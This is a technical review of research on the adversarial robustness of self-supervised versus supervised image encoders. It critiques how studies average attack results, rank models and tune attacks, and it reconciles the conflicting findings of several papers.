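Taking the minimum over attacks for each seed and then averaging can never give a higher number than averaging over seeds first. The proof is the same as the one that per-example worst-case accuracy can't exceed the lowest single-attack accuracy, with seeds in place of images. The two results are equal only if the same attack gives the lowest accuracy for every seed.

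Whether we take the minimum or the mean first can change which method scores higher. Suppose a second method has two seeds that both score 33% under A and 38% under B. Its combined score is 33% in either order. It leads the other method by 33% to 30% if we take the minimum first, but trails by 33% to 35% if we take the mean first.

Taking the minimum first is usually the better choice, because an attacker faces one encoder and can pick the attack that works best on it. In the example, neither seed's encoder keeps 35% accuracy against such an attacker. Taking the mean first assumes the attacker must choose one attack before knowing which encoder they will face. If a paper reports only the mean for each attack, readers can calculate the 35% but not the 30%.

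The same inequality applies to universal perturbations, where the attacker adds a single δ to every image instead of computing a new one each time. Let Rᵢ(δ) be 1 if the classifier is correct on xᵢ + δ, and 0 otherwise. Then

(1/n) Σᵢ min over δ of Rᵢ(δ) ≤ min over δ of (1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ(δ).

The left side is robust accuracy, and the right side is accuracy under the best universal perturbation. A universal attack therefore gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy at the same budget. It is still a real threat, since some attackers have to prepare one perturbation in advance.

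### Accuracy under attack or relative drop

Many papers report the relative drop instead of the accuracy under attack:

drop = 100 × (1 − accuracy under attack / clean accuracy).

Ranking models by relative drop in accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy under attack. If one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 40% and another's from 50% to 30%, the second has the smaller relative drop (40% against 50%) but makes more mistakes under attack.

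If no attack accidentally corrects a misclassified image, the relative drop is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the model to misclassify. But each model has its own set of correctly classified images, and a less accurate model may be right mainly on the easy ones, which could also be harder to attack. A fairer comparison would use only images that both models classify correctly, which requires the results for each image. The relative drop also favours useless models such as the constant encoder described earlier.

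Accuracy under attack is the better measure for someone deploying a classifier. The drop in accuracy helps show whether two models differ in robustness or just in clean accuracy, but only when reported alongside the clean accuracy.

### Budgets that cannot rank models

As the budget shrinks to zero, accuracy under attack approaches clean accuracy, so a very small budget ranks models by how well they classify ordinary images. As the budget grows, the accuracy of every ordinary encoder approaches 0%, and the differences between models become smaller than the error of the attack. If all the models score below 2%, an attack that breaks another 1% of the images could reorder them completely.

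A useful budget lies between these extremes, where accuracies are well below the clean values and well above zero. An evaluator who picks the budget after seeing the results can also choose which method ranks first, so fixing several budgets in advance and reporting the results for all of them is safer.

### The comparison and its conclusions

Çağatan and colleagues tested eight ResNet-50 encoders, all pretrained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Only the supervised encoder, a standard model from the PyTorch library, used the labels. The other seven were public checkpoints, one each for Barlow Twins, BYOL, DINO, SimCLR, VICReg, MoCoV3 (a contrastive method with a moving-average network) and SwAV (which assigns images to clusters). Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy list 34 attacks on these models in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning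 in Vision*. Eighteen are instance attacks, which compute a separate perturbation for each image, and 16 are universal.

The paper's abstract says that self-supervised models "generally exhibit better robustness" than the supervised model on ImageNet. It adds that this advantage extends to other datasets with a linear probe, narrows considerably after fine-tuning, and diminishes in segmentation and detection. The introduction goes further, saying that self-supervised models are "consistently" more robust on ImageNet. These claims rest mainly on averages over attacks and the corresponding relative drops.

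Çağatan and colleagues give no explicit reason for taking a mean, but they argue for using a wide range of attacks. They point out that most earlier work on contrastive learning used small datasets and relied on FGSM and PGD, and that many evaluations neglected universal perturbations. They value universal perturbations because these depend little on the particular image and so expose properties of the model. That is a good reason to run universal attacks, but not to average them with the others. The mean over 34 attacks is the expected accuracy against someone who picks one of them at random, but a real attacker would choose a strong one.

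### ImageNet recomputed

The table uses the accuracies that Çağatan and colleagues report for each attack. The third column gives the lowest accuracy under FGSM, 20-step PGD and 40-step PGD, which all have a maximum-norm budget of 0.25. The last two columns cover all 34 attacks. All values are percentages.

| Encoder | Clean | ε = 0.25, lowest of three | ε = 1, 40-step PGD | Instance mean | Universal mean | Mean of all 34 | Relative drop |
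|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 71.20 | 42.38 | 1.19 | 33.14 | 40.24 | 36.48 | 48.8 |
| BYOL | 74.57 | 39.41 | 0.50 | 32.86 | 45.79 | 38.94 | 47.8 |
| DINO | 75.28 | 24.68 | 0.14 | 27.28 | 41.88 | 34.16 | 54.6 |
| MoCoV3 | 74.57 | 42.39 | 0.82 | 34.04 | 47.82 | 40.53 | 45.6 |
| SimCLR | 68.90 | 24.29 | 0.20 | 26.63 | 38.25 | 32.10 | 53.4 |
| Supervised | 76.13 | 35.26 | 0.28 | 31.39 | 37.99 | 34.50 | 54.7 |
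| SwAV | 75.27 | 24.71 | 0.14 | 27.87 | 37.83 | 32.56 | 56.7 |
| VICReg | 71.26 | 42.41 | 1.20 | 33.12 | 41.30 | 36.98 | 48.1 |

The budgets have no stated unit, but they are almost certainly in pixel levels out of 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.25 would be about 64 levels, and no ordinary encoder should keep 42% accuracy under a PGD attack that large. If so, RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255 is 16 times the smaller budget and four times the larger one.

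At ε = 0.25, the supervised encoder has lower accuracy under attack than four self-supervised encoders and higher accuracy than three others (DINO, SimCLR and SwAV). The split is the same for ten instance attacks (both FGSM settings, all five PGD settings, the FGSM variants DI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, and Pixle, which alters a small number of pixels) and for the mean over all 34 attacks. "Consistently" is therefore too strong a word for the ImageNet results.

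Relative drop makes the self-supervised encoders look better. By that measure, the supervised encoder beats only SwAV. SimCLR shows the effect most clearly, because it has the lowest mean accuracy under attack of all eight encoders but a smaller relative drop than the supervised encoder. Its clean accuracy is 7 points lower than the supervised encoder's, so it had less accuracy to lose.

We learn little from the strongest and weakest attacks. If the test used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the best encoder still classified about 600 of them correctly under 40-step PGD at ε = 1, and the worst about 70. The weakest attack, OnePixel, changes a single pixel. It lowers accuracy by at most 3 points and leaves the encoders in the order of their clean accuracy, apart from a tie between BYOL and MoCoV3.

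One attack, EADEN, reduces every model's accuracy to 0%. It searches for a small perturbation by trading size against success, and the supplement gives no size limit for it. A score of 0% therefore shows only that some successful perturbation exists, and the useful result would be how large it had to be. Because of EADEN, every encoder's lowest accuracy over all 34 attacks is also 0%. This minimum is useless because the attacks do not share a threat model, and an average over them has the same problem.

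### When one step beats forty

At ε = 0.25, FGSM reduced accuracy more than 40-step PGD did on six of the eight encoders, by as much as 2.5 points on SimCLR. FGSM should not outperform a well-tuned PGD at the same budget. Accuracy was also slightly higher after 40 PGD steps than after 20 on all eight encoders.

Both results suggest that PGD had poor settings at this budget. Too large a step size could explain them. If each step is at least twice as long as the budget, the projection pushes almost every pixel value to its upper or lower limit, and the attack jumps between corners of the allowed region instead of refining its position. If the attack returns the last image rather than the best one it found, extra steps can undo a success. The supplement gives no step sizes, so this explanation is a guess.

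The problem may also have affected the encoders unequally. On the supervised encoder, 40-step PGD was 3.4 points more effective than FGSM. BYOL leads the supervised encoder by 0.6 points under FGSM and by 4.4 under 40-step PGD, but some of the larger lead may be due only to a poor PGD search on BYOL. Running AutoAttack on both encoders at ε = 0.25 would test this directly.

### What drives the averages

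Five instance attacks (TAP, OnePixel, SPSA, Jitter and TI-FGSM) leave every encoder above 55%. Together they account for about 60% of the supervised encoder's instance mean. TAP and TI-FGSM are weak here because they are meant to fool models other than the one used to compute their gradients. Another six instance attacks leave every encoder below 6%.

The remaining seven account for most of the differences, including 87% of MoCoV3's 6.8-point lead over DINO in the instance mean. FGSM and the two PGD runs at ε = 0.25 alone account for 42% of that lead, although they are nearly the same attack, counted three times in the average. Removing only FGSM at this budget puts DINO ahead of the supervised encoder in the mean of the remaining 33 attacks, by 34.44% to 34.37%, so their order in the full average is not meaningful.

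The next table gives the mean result of the seven self-supervised encoders minus the supervised result, in percentage points. It uses the averages Çağatan and colleagues report for ImageNet and for nine smaller datasets.

| Test | Instance attacks | Universal attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, linear probe | −0.7 | +3.9 | +1.5 |
| Nine datasets, linear probe | +4.4 | +5.8 | +5.0 |
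| Nine datasets, fine-tuned | −1.6 | +2.5 | +0.5 |

On ImageNet, the 3.9-point self-supervised advantage in the combined average comes entirely from universal attacks. One of these, SSP, accounts for about two-fifths of it. SSP is designed to distort the network's internal features as much as possible, and it left the supervised encoder at 9.4% and the others between 23% and 49%.

Under FG-UAP, the strongest universal attack, accuracy is between 1.0% and 4.3%, while mean accuracy across the universal attacks is 38% to 48%. MoCoV3 has the highest mean, but its accuracy under FG-UAP is 3.1%, lower than that of Barlow Twins. The universal attacks also have no stated budget. An instance attack such as PGD could use any universal perturbation within its own budget, here 0.25, so FG-UAP's perturbations must be much larger than that unless PGD failed badly.

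### Linear probes on other datasets

The table shows accuracy under one attack, 40-step PGD, at one budget, ε = 0.25. DTD is a collection of textures. These results support the claim about linear probes on other datasets much better than the claim about ImageNet.

| Dataset | Supervised (%) | Seven self-supervised encoders (%) | Supervised rank of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 35.4 | 25.9–42.6 | 5 |
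| Aircraft | 1.6 | 3.3–11.1 | 8 |
| Caltech-101 | 59.2 | 62.3–79.8 | 8 |
| Cars | 1.7 | 3.1–15.5 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.5 | 20.7–34.4 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.9 | 8.2–20.7 | 3 |
| DTD | 40.3 | 39.0–51.7 | 7 |
| Flowers | 37.3 | 46.7–66.4 | 8 |
| Food | 11.4 | 13.5–28.8 | 8 |
| Pets | 52.2 | 43.4–71.3 | 5 |

The supervised encoder comes last on five of the nine smaller datasets. On Flowers, where its clean accuracy is within 5 points of every other encoder's, it trails the next encoder by 9 points under attack. But it does well on the two CIFAR datasets. Most earlier robustness studies used CIFAR, so the choice of dataset could easily have reversed the conclusion.

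On CIFAR-10, the ranking under FGSM also depends on the budget. The supervised encoder comes first at ε = 0.25, with 42.8%, and last at ε = 1, with 29.7%. But every self-supervised encoder scores higher at the larger budget, with SwAV rising from 19.4% to 47.5%. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so FGSM must have failed on those encoders at ε = 1, and the supervised encoder's last place is an artefact. Under PGD at ε = 1, all eight encoders score 0.03% or less.

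When results are averaged over datasets, as with seeds, it matters whether the worst attack is chosen before or after averaging. SimCLR scores 24.3% under FGSM and 26.8% under 40-step PGD on ImageNet, but 37.9% and 22.5% on CIFAR-10. Taking the lower score on each dataset and then averaging gives 23.4%, while averaging each attack's scores first and then taking the lower mean gives 24.6%.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

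Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy also fine-tuned the whole network on each dataset. Compared with a linear probe, this reduced the mean relative drop from about 60% to 49% under instance attacks and from 49% to 43% under universal attacks. Fine-tuning helped these ordinary encoders, but standard fine-tuning destroys the robustness of adversarially pretrained ones.

It also changed the order. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.25 that Çağatan and colleagues report, along with two ratios they use to explain it.

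| Encoder | Probe: accuracy (%) | Probe: direction ratio | Probe: magnitude ratio | Fine-tuned: accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned: direction ratio | Fine-tuned: magnitude ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 33.0 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 66.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| BYOL | 31.0 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 67.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| DINO | 27.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| MoCoV3 | 33.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 72.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| SimCLR | 37.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 67.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
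| Supervised | 42.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 62.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| SwAV | 19.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 79.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| VICReg | 33.0 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 68.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The supervised encoder is the most robust of the eight with a linear probe and the least robust after fine-tuning, while SwAV moves from last to first. The rank correlation between the two columns of accuracies is about −0.6. Under the same attack on CIFAR-100, the ranking changes less, with the supervised encoder falling from first to third.

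Other datasets show the opposite. On Aircraft and Cars, the supervised encoder has the lowest instance mean with a linear probe and the highest after fine-tuning (9.8% and 45.4% on Aircraft). After fine-tuning, its instance mean is among the top three on seven of the nine datasets and last on the other two, CIFAR-10 and DTD. The average over datasets therefore gives a fair overall picture of a narrowing gap, but it combines large changes in opposite directions.

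Çağatan and colleagues compared the relative drop on ImageNet with the drop after fine-tuning and found a rank correlation of 0.12 for instance attacks and 0.88 for universal attacks. They conclude that vulnerability to universal perturbations lies deeper in the network. The choice of attacks may contribute to the higher correlation. Three of the 16 universal attacks belong to the L4A family, which targets the lower layers because fine-tuning changes them least.

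The averages for instance attacks on fine-tuned models need caution because readers cannot check them. In the supplement, the rows for individual instance attacks are identical in all nine fine-tuning tables, and they repeat the Aircraft results for linear probes. The printed averages do not match these rows, so they probably come from the correct data. Three of the combined averages are also higher than both of the averages they combine, which is impossible. For Barlow Twins on Food, for example, the instance mean is 27.80%, the universal mean is 35.93% and the combined mean is 35.94%.

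### The direction and magnitude ratios

To find out whether vulnerability comes from the encoder or from the classifier on top, Çağatan and colleagues compared how far FGSM moves the features with how far it moves the class scores. With f and l the features and scores of a clean image, and f′ and l′ those of its attacked version, they define

D = mean(1 − cos(l, l′)) / mean(1 − cos(f, f′)) and M = mean ‖l − l′‖ / mean ‖f − f′‖.

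The direction ratio, D, compares how much the score vector and the feature vector turn, measured by one minus the cosine. A value of 3 means that the score vector turns three times as much as the feature vector. The magnitude ratio, M, compares the lengths of the two displacements.

Çağatan and colleagues then used D and M together to predict each encoder's relative drop. With linear probes, the two ratios explained 71% of the variance on CIFAR-10, 85% on CIFAR-100 and 56% on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, the figures were 52% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100. They suggest that a linear probe can't compensate for shifts in the features and instead amplifies them, while fine-tuning lets the classifier stabilise its predictions.

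This evidence is weak because, with eight encoders and two predictors, random numbers would explain 29% of the variance on average, and 56% or more about one time in eight. Only the CIFAR-100 result is far outside that range. The paper also interprets the ratios inconsistently. Its table labels values above 1.5 as "backbone dominant", but its text attributes a high direction ratio to instability in the head, which fits the definition better.

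Both ratios can also change when the classifier's decisions do not. For a linear probe, l − l′ = W(f − f′), so doubling W doubles M. The supervised encoder's low M on ImageNet (3.0, compared with 7.7 to 17.4 for the others) may simply reflect the scale of its features or weights. D does not depend on scale, but adding a constant to every score changes it. If an attack changes two scores from (2, 0) to (0, 2), then 1 − cos is 1. Adding 10 to every score gives (12, 10) and (10, 12), and 1 − cos falls to 0.016. A useful version of D would subtract the mean score before taking the cosine.

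### Segmentation and detection

For segmentation, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy trained a DeepLabV3+ model on top of each encoder and averaged the results over seven attacks. With frozen encoders on Pascal VOC, the supervised model had an average mIoU of 16.5%, while the self-supervised models had between 18.8% and 20.5%. On the Cityscapes dataset of street scenes, the supervised model came third. Because all the models lose roughly three-quarters or more of their performance, Çağatan and colleagues suspect that the attacks exploit the segmentation layers more than the encoder.

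The Pascal VOC results with unfrozen encoders show how much a single weak attack can distort an average. The supervised model ranks first with 18.7%, and the others range from 12.0% to 16.7%. But the Asma attack lowered the supervised model's mIoU only from 77.35% to 77.30%, while it lowered SimCLR's from 71.96% to 32.06%. Without Asma, all eight averages lie between 8.7% and 9.2%. The supervised model also had a different training history, because a ready-made version was used after attempts to reproduce it failed.

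The detection tests used a Faster R-CNN model and measured mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects the detector finds with how often it is right. With frozen encoders on INRIA Person, a set of photographs of people, the supervised model ranked fifth under attack (18.0%). Fine-tuning the encoders widened the gap instead of narrowing it, and the supervised model fell to last place with 9.9%, compared with 14.6% to 22.7% for the others. It was also last with frozen encoders on COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes, so the advantage of self-supervision disappears less clearly in detection than in segmentation.

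### Architecture, training length and momentum

Averages also affect the study's secondary conclusions. Çağatan and colleagues report that MoCoV3 is less robust as a vision transformer than as a ResNet, even in a version with four times as many parameters. But this larger transformer does better than the ResNet against instance attacks. At ε = 0.25, it keeps 45.1% under 40-step PGD, compared with 42.6% for the ResNet, and its mean over the instance attacks is also higher. It falls behind in the overall average only because of the universal attacks.

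About 70% of the transformer's deficit in the overall mean comes from one universal attack, ASV, which leaves the ResNet at 67.6% accuracy and the transformer at 0.10%. All seven transformers in the supplement score exactly 0.10% under ASV. A classifier that assigns every ImageNet image to the same class would also score 0.10%, so the attack may have produced invalid images. The result for DINO is more reliable. DINO's accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.25 rises from 25.9% with a ResNet to 51.0% with a transformer of similar size.

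They also conclude that longer pretraining barely affects robustness to instance attacks, with gains of about 1% for SwAV and MoCoV3. But between 100 and 800 epochs, SwAV's accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.25 rose from 19.1% to 26.7%, while its clean accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. Averaging over attacks hides most of this gain because many of the other attacks leave accuracy close to zero or close to the clean value regardless of training length.

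Their explanation for MoCoV3's strong results is also partly doubtful. They credit its momentum encoder (the moving-average network) and its prediction head (a small extra network used in pretraining). But the first version of MoCo also had a momentum encoder, and its relative drop was 71%, compared with 46% for MoCoV3. The prediction head remains a plausible cause, although MoCoV3 also differs from its predecessor in batch size and, slightly, in augmentations.

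### What the published tables leave open

Two of the seven self-supervised encoders, Barlow Twins and VICReg, may not be independent. On ImageNet, they differ by at most 0.05 points under 16 of the 18 instance attacks. With linear probes, they have identical clean accuracies on Flowers (94.92%) and Pets (89.13%). Separately pretrained networks should not agree this closely, and Çağatan and colleagues offer no explanation. The same encoder may have ended up in both columns, but some universal attacks do separate the two, and one leaves Barlow Twins at 27.6% and VICReg at 58.2%. If the encoders are the same, only three distinct self-supervised encoders beat the supervised one on ImageNet, rather than four.

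A few printed values are wrong but easy to correct. BYOL's accuracy under one universal attack is 67.21% in the main ImageNet table and 71.21% in a later one, and only the later value matches the printed average. MoCoV3's accuracy on Caltech-101 falls from 92.89% to 74.95% under universal attacks, a relative drop of 19%, not the printed 7%.

Other gaps need new experiments or unpublished data. Applying the minimum-first rule over seeds requires several checkpoints per method, and the comparison has only one. Computing the per-example worst case requires the results for each image, but the table does put bounds on it. If neither attack corrects a misclassified image, the share of images classified correctly under both attacks is at least the sum of the two attack accuracies minus the clean accuracy, and at most the lower of the two attack accuracies. For FGSM and 40-step PGD at ε = 0.25, this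 gives a range of 13.8% to 42.4% for Barlow Twins and 0% to 35.4% for the supervised encoder. Barlow Twins probably has the higher worst-case accuracy, because the two attacks are likely to break mostly the same images, but the ranges overlap, so the published numbers do not prove it.

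## Why studies disagree on whether self-supervised encoders are more robust

Çağatan and colleagues reported that self-supervised encoders were more robust on ImageNet. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, reported that contrastive ones were less robust. Other studies are also split, but several of them measured different things, so their results are compatible.

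### The published findings

Gupta and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three losses: cross-entropy with labels, a contrastive loss that uses labels to treat all images of a class as positive pairs (SupCon), and SimCLR's contrastive loss, which uses no labels. Every network trained for 1,000 epochs with nearly the same augmentations, and the results are averages over five training runs. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the cross-entropy, SupCon and SimCLR networks had accuracies of 18.6%, 24.3% and 13.7% on CIFAR-10, and 13.6%, 11.9% and 8.7% on CIFAR-100. The self-supervised network came last in all 12 comparisons, six on each dataset.

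*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) changed images by brightening them, darkening them, or cutting them into patches and shuffling the patches, but used no attacks. Self-supervised encoders lost less accuracy than supervised ones when the changes affected only the later task, but more when they affected the pretraining images. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that SimCLR degraded faster than supervised learning as corruptions such as fog and frost became more severe.

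In *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, Mehlman and Narayanan (2025) found that contrastive features resist adversarial perturbations better than supervised features. They also found that classes overlap more in contrastive features, which limits the robustness of a classifier built on them.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised, contrastive, masked-image (MAE) and diffusion (DDPM) training, but it tested whether features useful to one kind of training are useful to the others. Parmar's *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, a summary of a student project, compared two sizes of DINOv2 with MoCoV3 and included no supervised encoder.

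The table sets these studies against their protocols. Çağatan and colleagues are included for comparison.

| Study and test | Encoders | Classifier | Encoder runs | Attack or corruption | Summary | Self-supervised compared with supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, CIFAR | ResNet-50 | Not stated | 5 | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack at 1/255 | Mean over runs, relative drop | Less robust |
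| Gupta and colleagues, ImageNet | Public ResNet-50s and transformers | Not stated | 1 each | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack at 0.25/255 | Accuracy and relative drop per attack | Depends on the method |
| Çağatan and colleagues, ImageNet | Public ResNet-50s | Linear probe | 1 each | 34 attacks | Mean over attacks, relative drop | Depends on the method |
| *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, later task | Public ResNet-50s and transformers | Nearest neighbours | 1 or 2 per method | Brightness, shuffled patches | Mean relative drop | More robust |
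| The same, pretraining | ResNet-18 | Linear probe or nearest neighbours | Mostly 1 | Brightness, shuffled patches | Mean relative drop | Less robust |
| Van Assel and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, SimCLR | Linear probe | 5 | 16 corruptions, also in the training data | Accuracy by severity | Less robust |
| Li and colleagues | SimCLR, MAE, DDPM, supervised | Linear probe | – | AutoAttack | Minimum over kinds of training | No ranking |
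| Parmar | DINOv2 and MoCoV3 transformers | Linear probe, with or without batch normalisation | 1 each | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack at 1/255, ImageNet-C | Accuracy per attack | No supervised encoder |

Hendrycks and colleagues' *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) is often cited in this debate, but it added a self-supervised task as an extra loss in supervised adversarial training, so the network still learned from labels. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* cites it as evidence that self-supervised models are more robust to attacks. Gupta and colleagues treat their results as evidence against the idea that self-supervision helps, at least for contrastive methods. Both findings can be true, because an extra self-supervised loss may help a supervised network even if an encoder trained without labels is fragile.

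### Two ImageNet studies that mostly agree

The apparent conflict between Gupta and colleagues and Çağatan and colleagues largely disappears when we look at the results for individual encoders. The table shows the ImageNet accuracies (%) that Gupta and colleagues measured. Attack budgets are in pixel levels out of 255, and PGD ran for 40 steps.

| Encoder | Clean | FGSM, 0.25 | PGD, 0.25 | AutoAttack, 0.25 | PGD, 1 |
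|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 76.71 | 38.20 | 28.22 | 16.16 | 0.65 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50 | 68.95 | 24.33 | 10.89 | 4.41 | 0.24 |
| SwAV ResNet-50 | 75.34 | 23.35 | 11.73 | 10.81 | 0.20 |
| BYOL ResNet-50 | 74.56 | 39.40 | 32.61 | 17.34 | 1.89 |
| Supervised transformer | 81.07 | 61.44 | 59.57 | 46.99 | 27.53 |
| MoCoV3 transformer | 76.66 | 46.69 | 39.89 | 27.88 | 2.42 |
| DINO transformer | 77.99 | 58.36 | 57.95 | 51.46 | 14.14 |

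In Gupta and colleagues' results, BYOL is more robust than the supervised ResNet-50 under every attack, while SimCLR and SwAV are less robust. Çağatan and colleagues found the same split at this budget. The two studies probably used the same checkpoints for SimCLR and BYOL, since their clean and FGSM accuracies agree to within 0.05 points. Their main conclusions differ because they cover different sets of methods. Gupta and colleagues draw theirs about contrastive methods and count BYOL as an exception that supports their theory. Çağatan and colleagues draw theirs about seven methods together, including Barlow Twins and VICReg, which did well and which Gupta and colleagues did not test.

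The matching FGSM results also confirm that the later study's budget of 0.25 is in pixel levels. Because those results match, the later study's PGD attack was very likely badly tuned, as 40 steps left SimCLR with 26.8% accuracy in that study but 10.89% in the earlier one. BYOL's lead over the supervised encoder is 1.2 points under AutoAttack, compared with 4.4 under the later study's PGD, although the supervised checkpoints may differ. The PGD attack may also have inflated the leads of Barlow Twins, VICReg and MoCoV3 at this budget.

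The studies do disagree about MoCoV3. The MoCoV3 transformer trailed the supervised transformer by 19 points under AutoAttack, but the MoCoV3 ResNet-50 led the supervised encoder by about 7 points in the later study. The two comparisons differ in architecture, supervised baseline and attack strength, so the published data cannot show which difference matters.

Whether the DINO transformer is more robust than the supervised one depends on the attack and the budget. At a budget of 0.25, DINO trails by 1.6 points under PGD but leads by 4.5 under AutoAttack, which is the better guide. At a budget of 1, DINO trails by 13 points under PGD, though a stronger attack could reverse that order too.

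### Resistant features with overlapping classes

Mehlman and Narayanan made their positive claim about features, not classifiers, which may explain why they seem to contradict Gupta and colleagues. A classifier's robustness also depends on how far the features are from a class boundary. Suppose an attacker can move one encoder's features by 1, and the nearest boundary is 0.8 away. The attacker can move another encoder's features by 2, but the nearest boundary is 2.5 away. The first encoder's features are more resistant, but its classifier is less robust because the attack can push the features across the boundary.

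Gupta and colleagues measured a proxy for the distance from the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the distance within a class for SupCon and 1.19 times for the self-supervised network. This agrees with the overlap that Mehlman and Narayanan report. To confirm the reconciliation, researchers would need to measure feature movement and boundary distance on the same encoders, with features on a common scale.

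Mehlman and Narayanan start from the theory that supervised classifiers are vulnerable because they use any feature that predicts the label, including features an attacker can easily change. Li and colleagues tested part of this theory by building images with only robust features. To do this, they optimised random noise until an adversarially trained network gave it a similar representation to that of a real image. They repeated the process with an ordinary network to build images with only non-robust features, which look like noise to people. They then trained encoders on each kind of image and added a linear probe.

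On the non-robust version of Tiny ImageNet, supervised training kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached on real images, diffusion training kept 14.1% and contrastive training kept 7.4%. On the robust version, supervised training kept 88.0%, diffusion 86.1% and contrastive 77.5%. (The printed minimum for the non-robust version across all four kinds of training is 13.4%, which conflicts with the 7.4%.) Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training, and add that adversarial examples transfer poorly from one kind to another.

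Self-supervised encoders are still not robust. Li and colleagues found that those trained normally on the robust images remained largely vulnerable to AutoAttack. Contrastive encoders may avoid the shortcuts that supervised networks learn but learn different ones. The experiment can't show how much these other shortcuts harm robustness, because both artificial datasets were built from supervised networks. Repeating it with images built from a SimCLR encoder would help answer that.

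Their definition of robustness also shows how easily protocols get mixed up. The formula selects the probe that performs best on attacked images, which corresponds to adversarial linear fine-tuning (ALF), but the text describes a probe trained on clean images (SLF). The formula also takes a maximum over perturbations where an attacker would want the minimum, presumably by mistake.

### False negatives and evenly spread features

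Gupta and colleagues trace the vulnerability of contrastive encoders to false negatives, which are images of the same class that training pushes apart. SimCLR produces them because it pushes every image away from all others in the batch, whatever their class. This spreads the images evenly over the feature space, so classes occupy wide regions with narrow gaps between them. Many images then lie close to a boundary, where a small attack is enough to change the predicted class. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) cites this explanation and describes using labels as one remedy.

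The mathematical argument for the middle step is weak. It compares the area available per class, A/C, with the area per image, A/N, where A is the surface area of the sphere on which the features lie, and treats these areas as if they were distances. In many dimensions, a region can lose most of its area and barely become narrower. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so the area per image is 5,000 times smaller than the area per class. But with SimCLR's default of 128 output dimensions, an image's region is only about 6% narrower than a class's, because width scales with the 127th root of area. The features before the projection head may also be spread less evenly than those after it.

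The experimental evidence is better. Gupta and colleagues changed the loss so that pairs with very similar features no longer count as negatives. They lowered the similarity threshold from 0.99 to 0.7 during training, as the features became more reliable. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%. This closes about half the gap to SupCon's 24.3% and is slightly above the cross-entropy network's 18.6%. Whether supervised or self-supervised training is more robust on this dataset therefore depends on a detail of the contrastive loss and on which supervised method is used for comparison.

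However, two earlier ways of removing false negatives raised accuracy under attack only to 14.7% and 15.1%, although they improved clean accuracy more. It is also unclear whether the new method only stops pushing similar images apart or also pulls them together. The printed loss adds the similar images to the positive pairs, which contradicts a warning in the text. If the method does pull them together, some of the gain may come from tighter clusters rather than from removing false negatives.

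Comparing datasets with different numbers of classes is another way to test the false-negative explanation. With classes of equal size, about 10% of SimCLR's negatives are false on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.1% on ImageNet. If false negatives caused most of the vulnerability, the gap between SimCLR and the cross-entropy network should shrink as the number of classes grows. Instead, SimCLR's relative drop under AutoAttack exceeded the cross-entropy network's by 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 6 on CIFAR-100 and 15 on ImageNet. This does not refute the explanation, because the ImageNet test used a smaller budget and public checkpoints with different training recipes, but false negatives alone are unlikely to account for the pattern.

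Results for other methods don't fully match the negative-pair explanation either. SimCLR and MoCoV3 both use negative pairs, but among the ResNet-50s tested by Çağatan and colleagues, SimCLR did worse than the supervised encoder at the smaller budget and MoCoV3 did not. DINO and SwAV also did worse, although they use no negative pairs. Gupta and colleagues explain SwAV by noting that it forces its clusters to be equally large, which also spreads the features. This broadens their explanation from negative pairs to evenly spread features in general.

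*Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* observed the same geometry but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. During supervised training, the features of images in the same class moved closer together, while MoCo v2's features stayed more evenly spread. The study then added a small reward for evenly spread features when training a supervised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy barely changed (94.18% to 94.21%), but accuracy rose from 37.85% to 42.22% when pixels were shuffled within patches and from 39.70% to 44.34% when whole patches were shuffled. Penalising the spread lowered accuracy under both kinds of shuffling.

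Spreading features evenly could help with shuffled images and hurt against attacks. Features that distinguish images within a class may keep some information after heavy damage, whereas small attacks exploit narrow gaps between classes. Neither study tested the same network on both shuffled images and attacks. Running AutoAttack at 1/255 on the supervised networks trained with and without the reward would directly test Gupta and colleagues' explanation.

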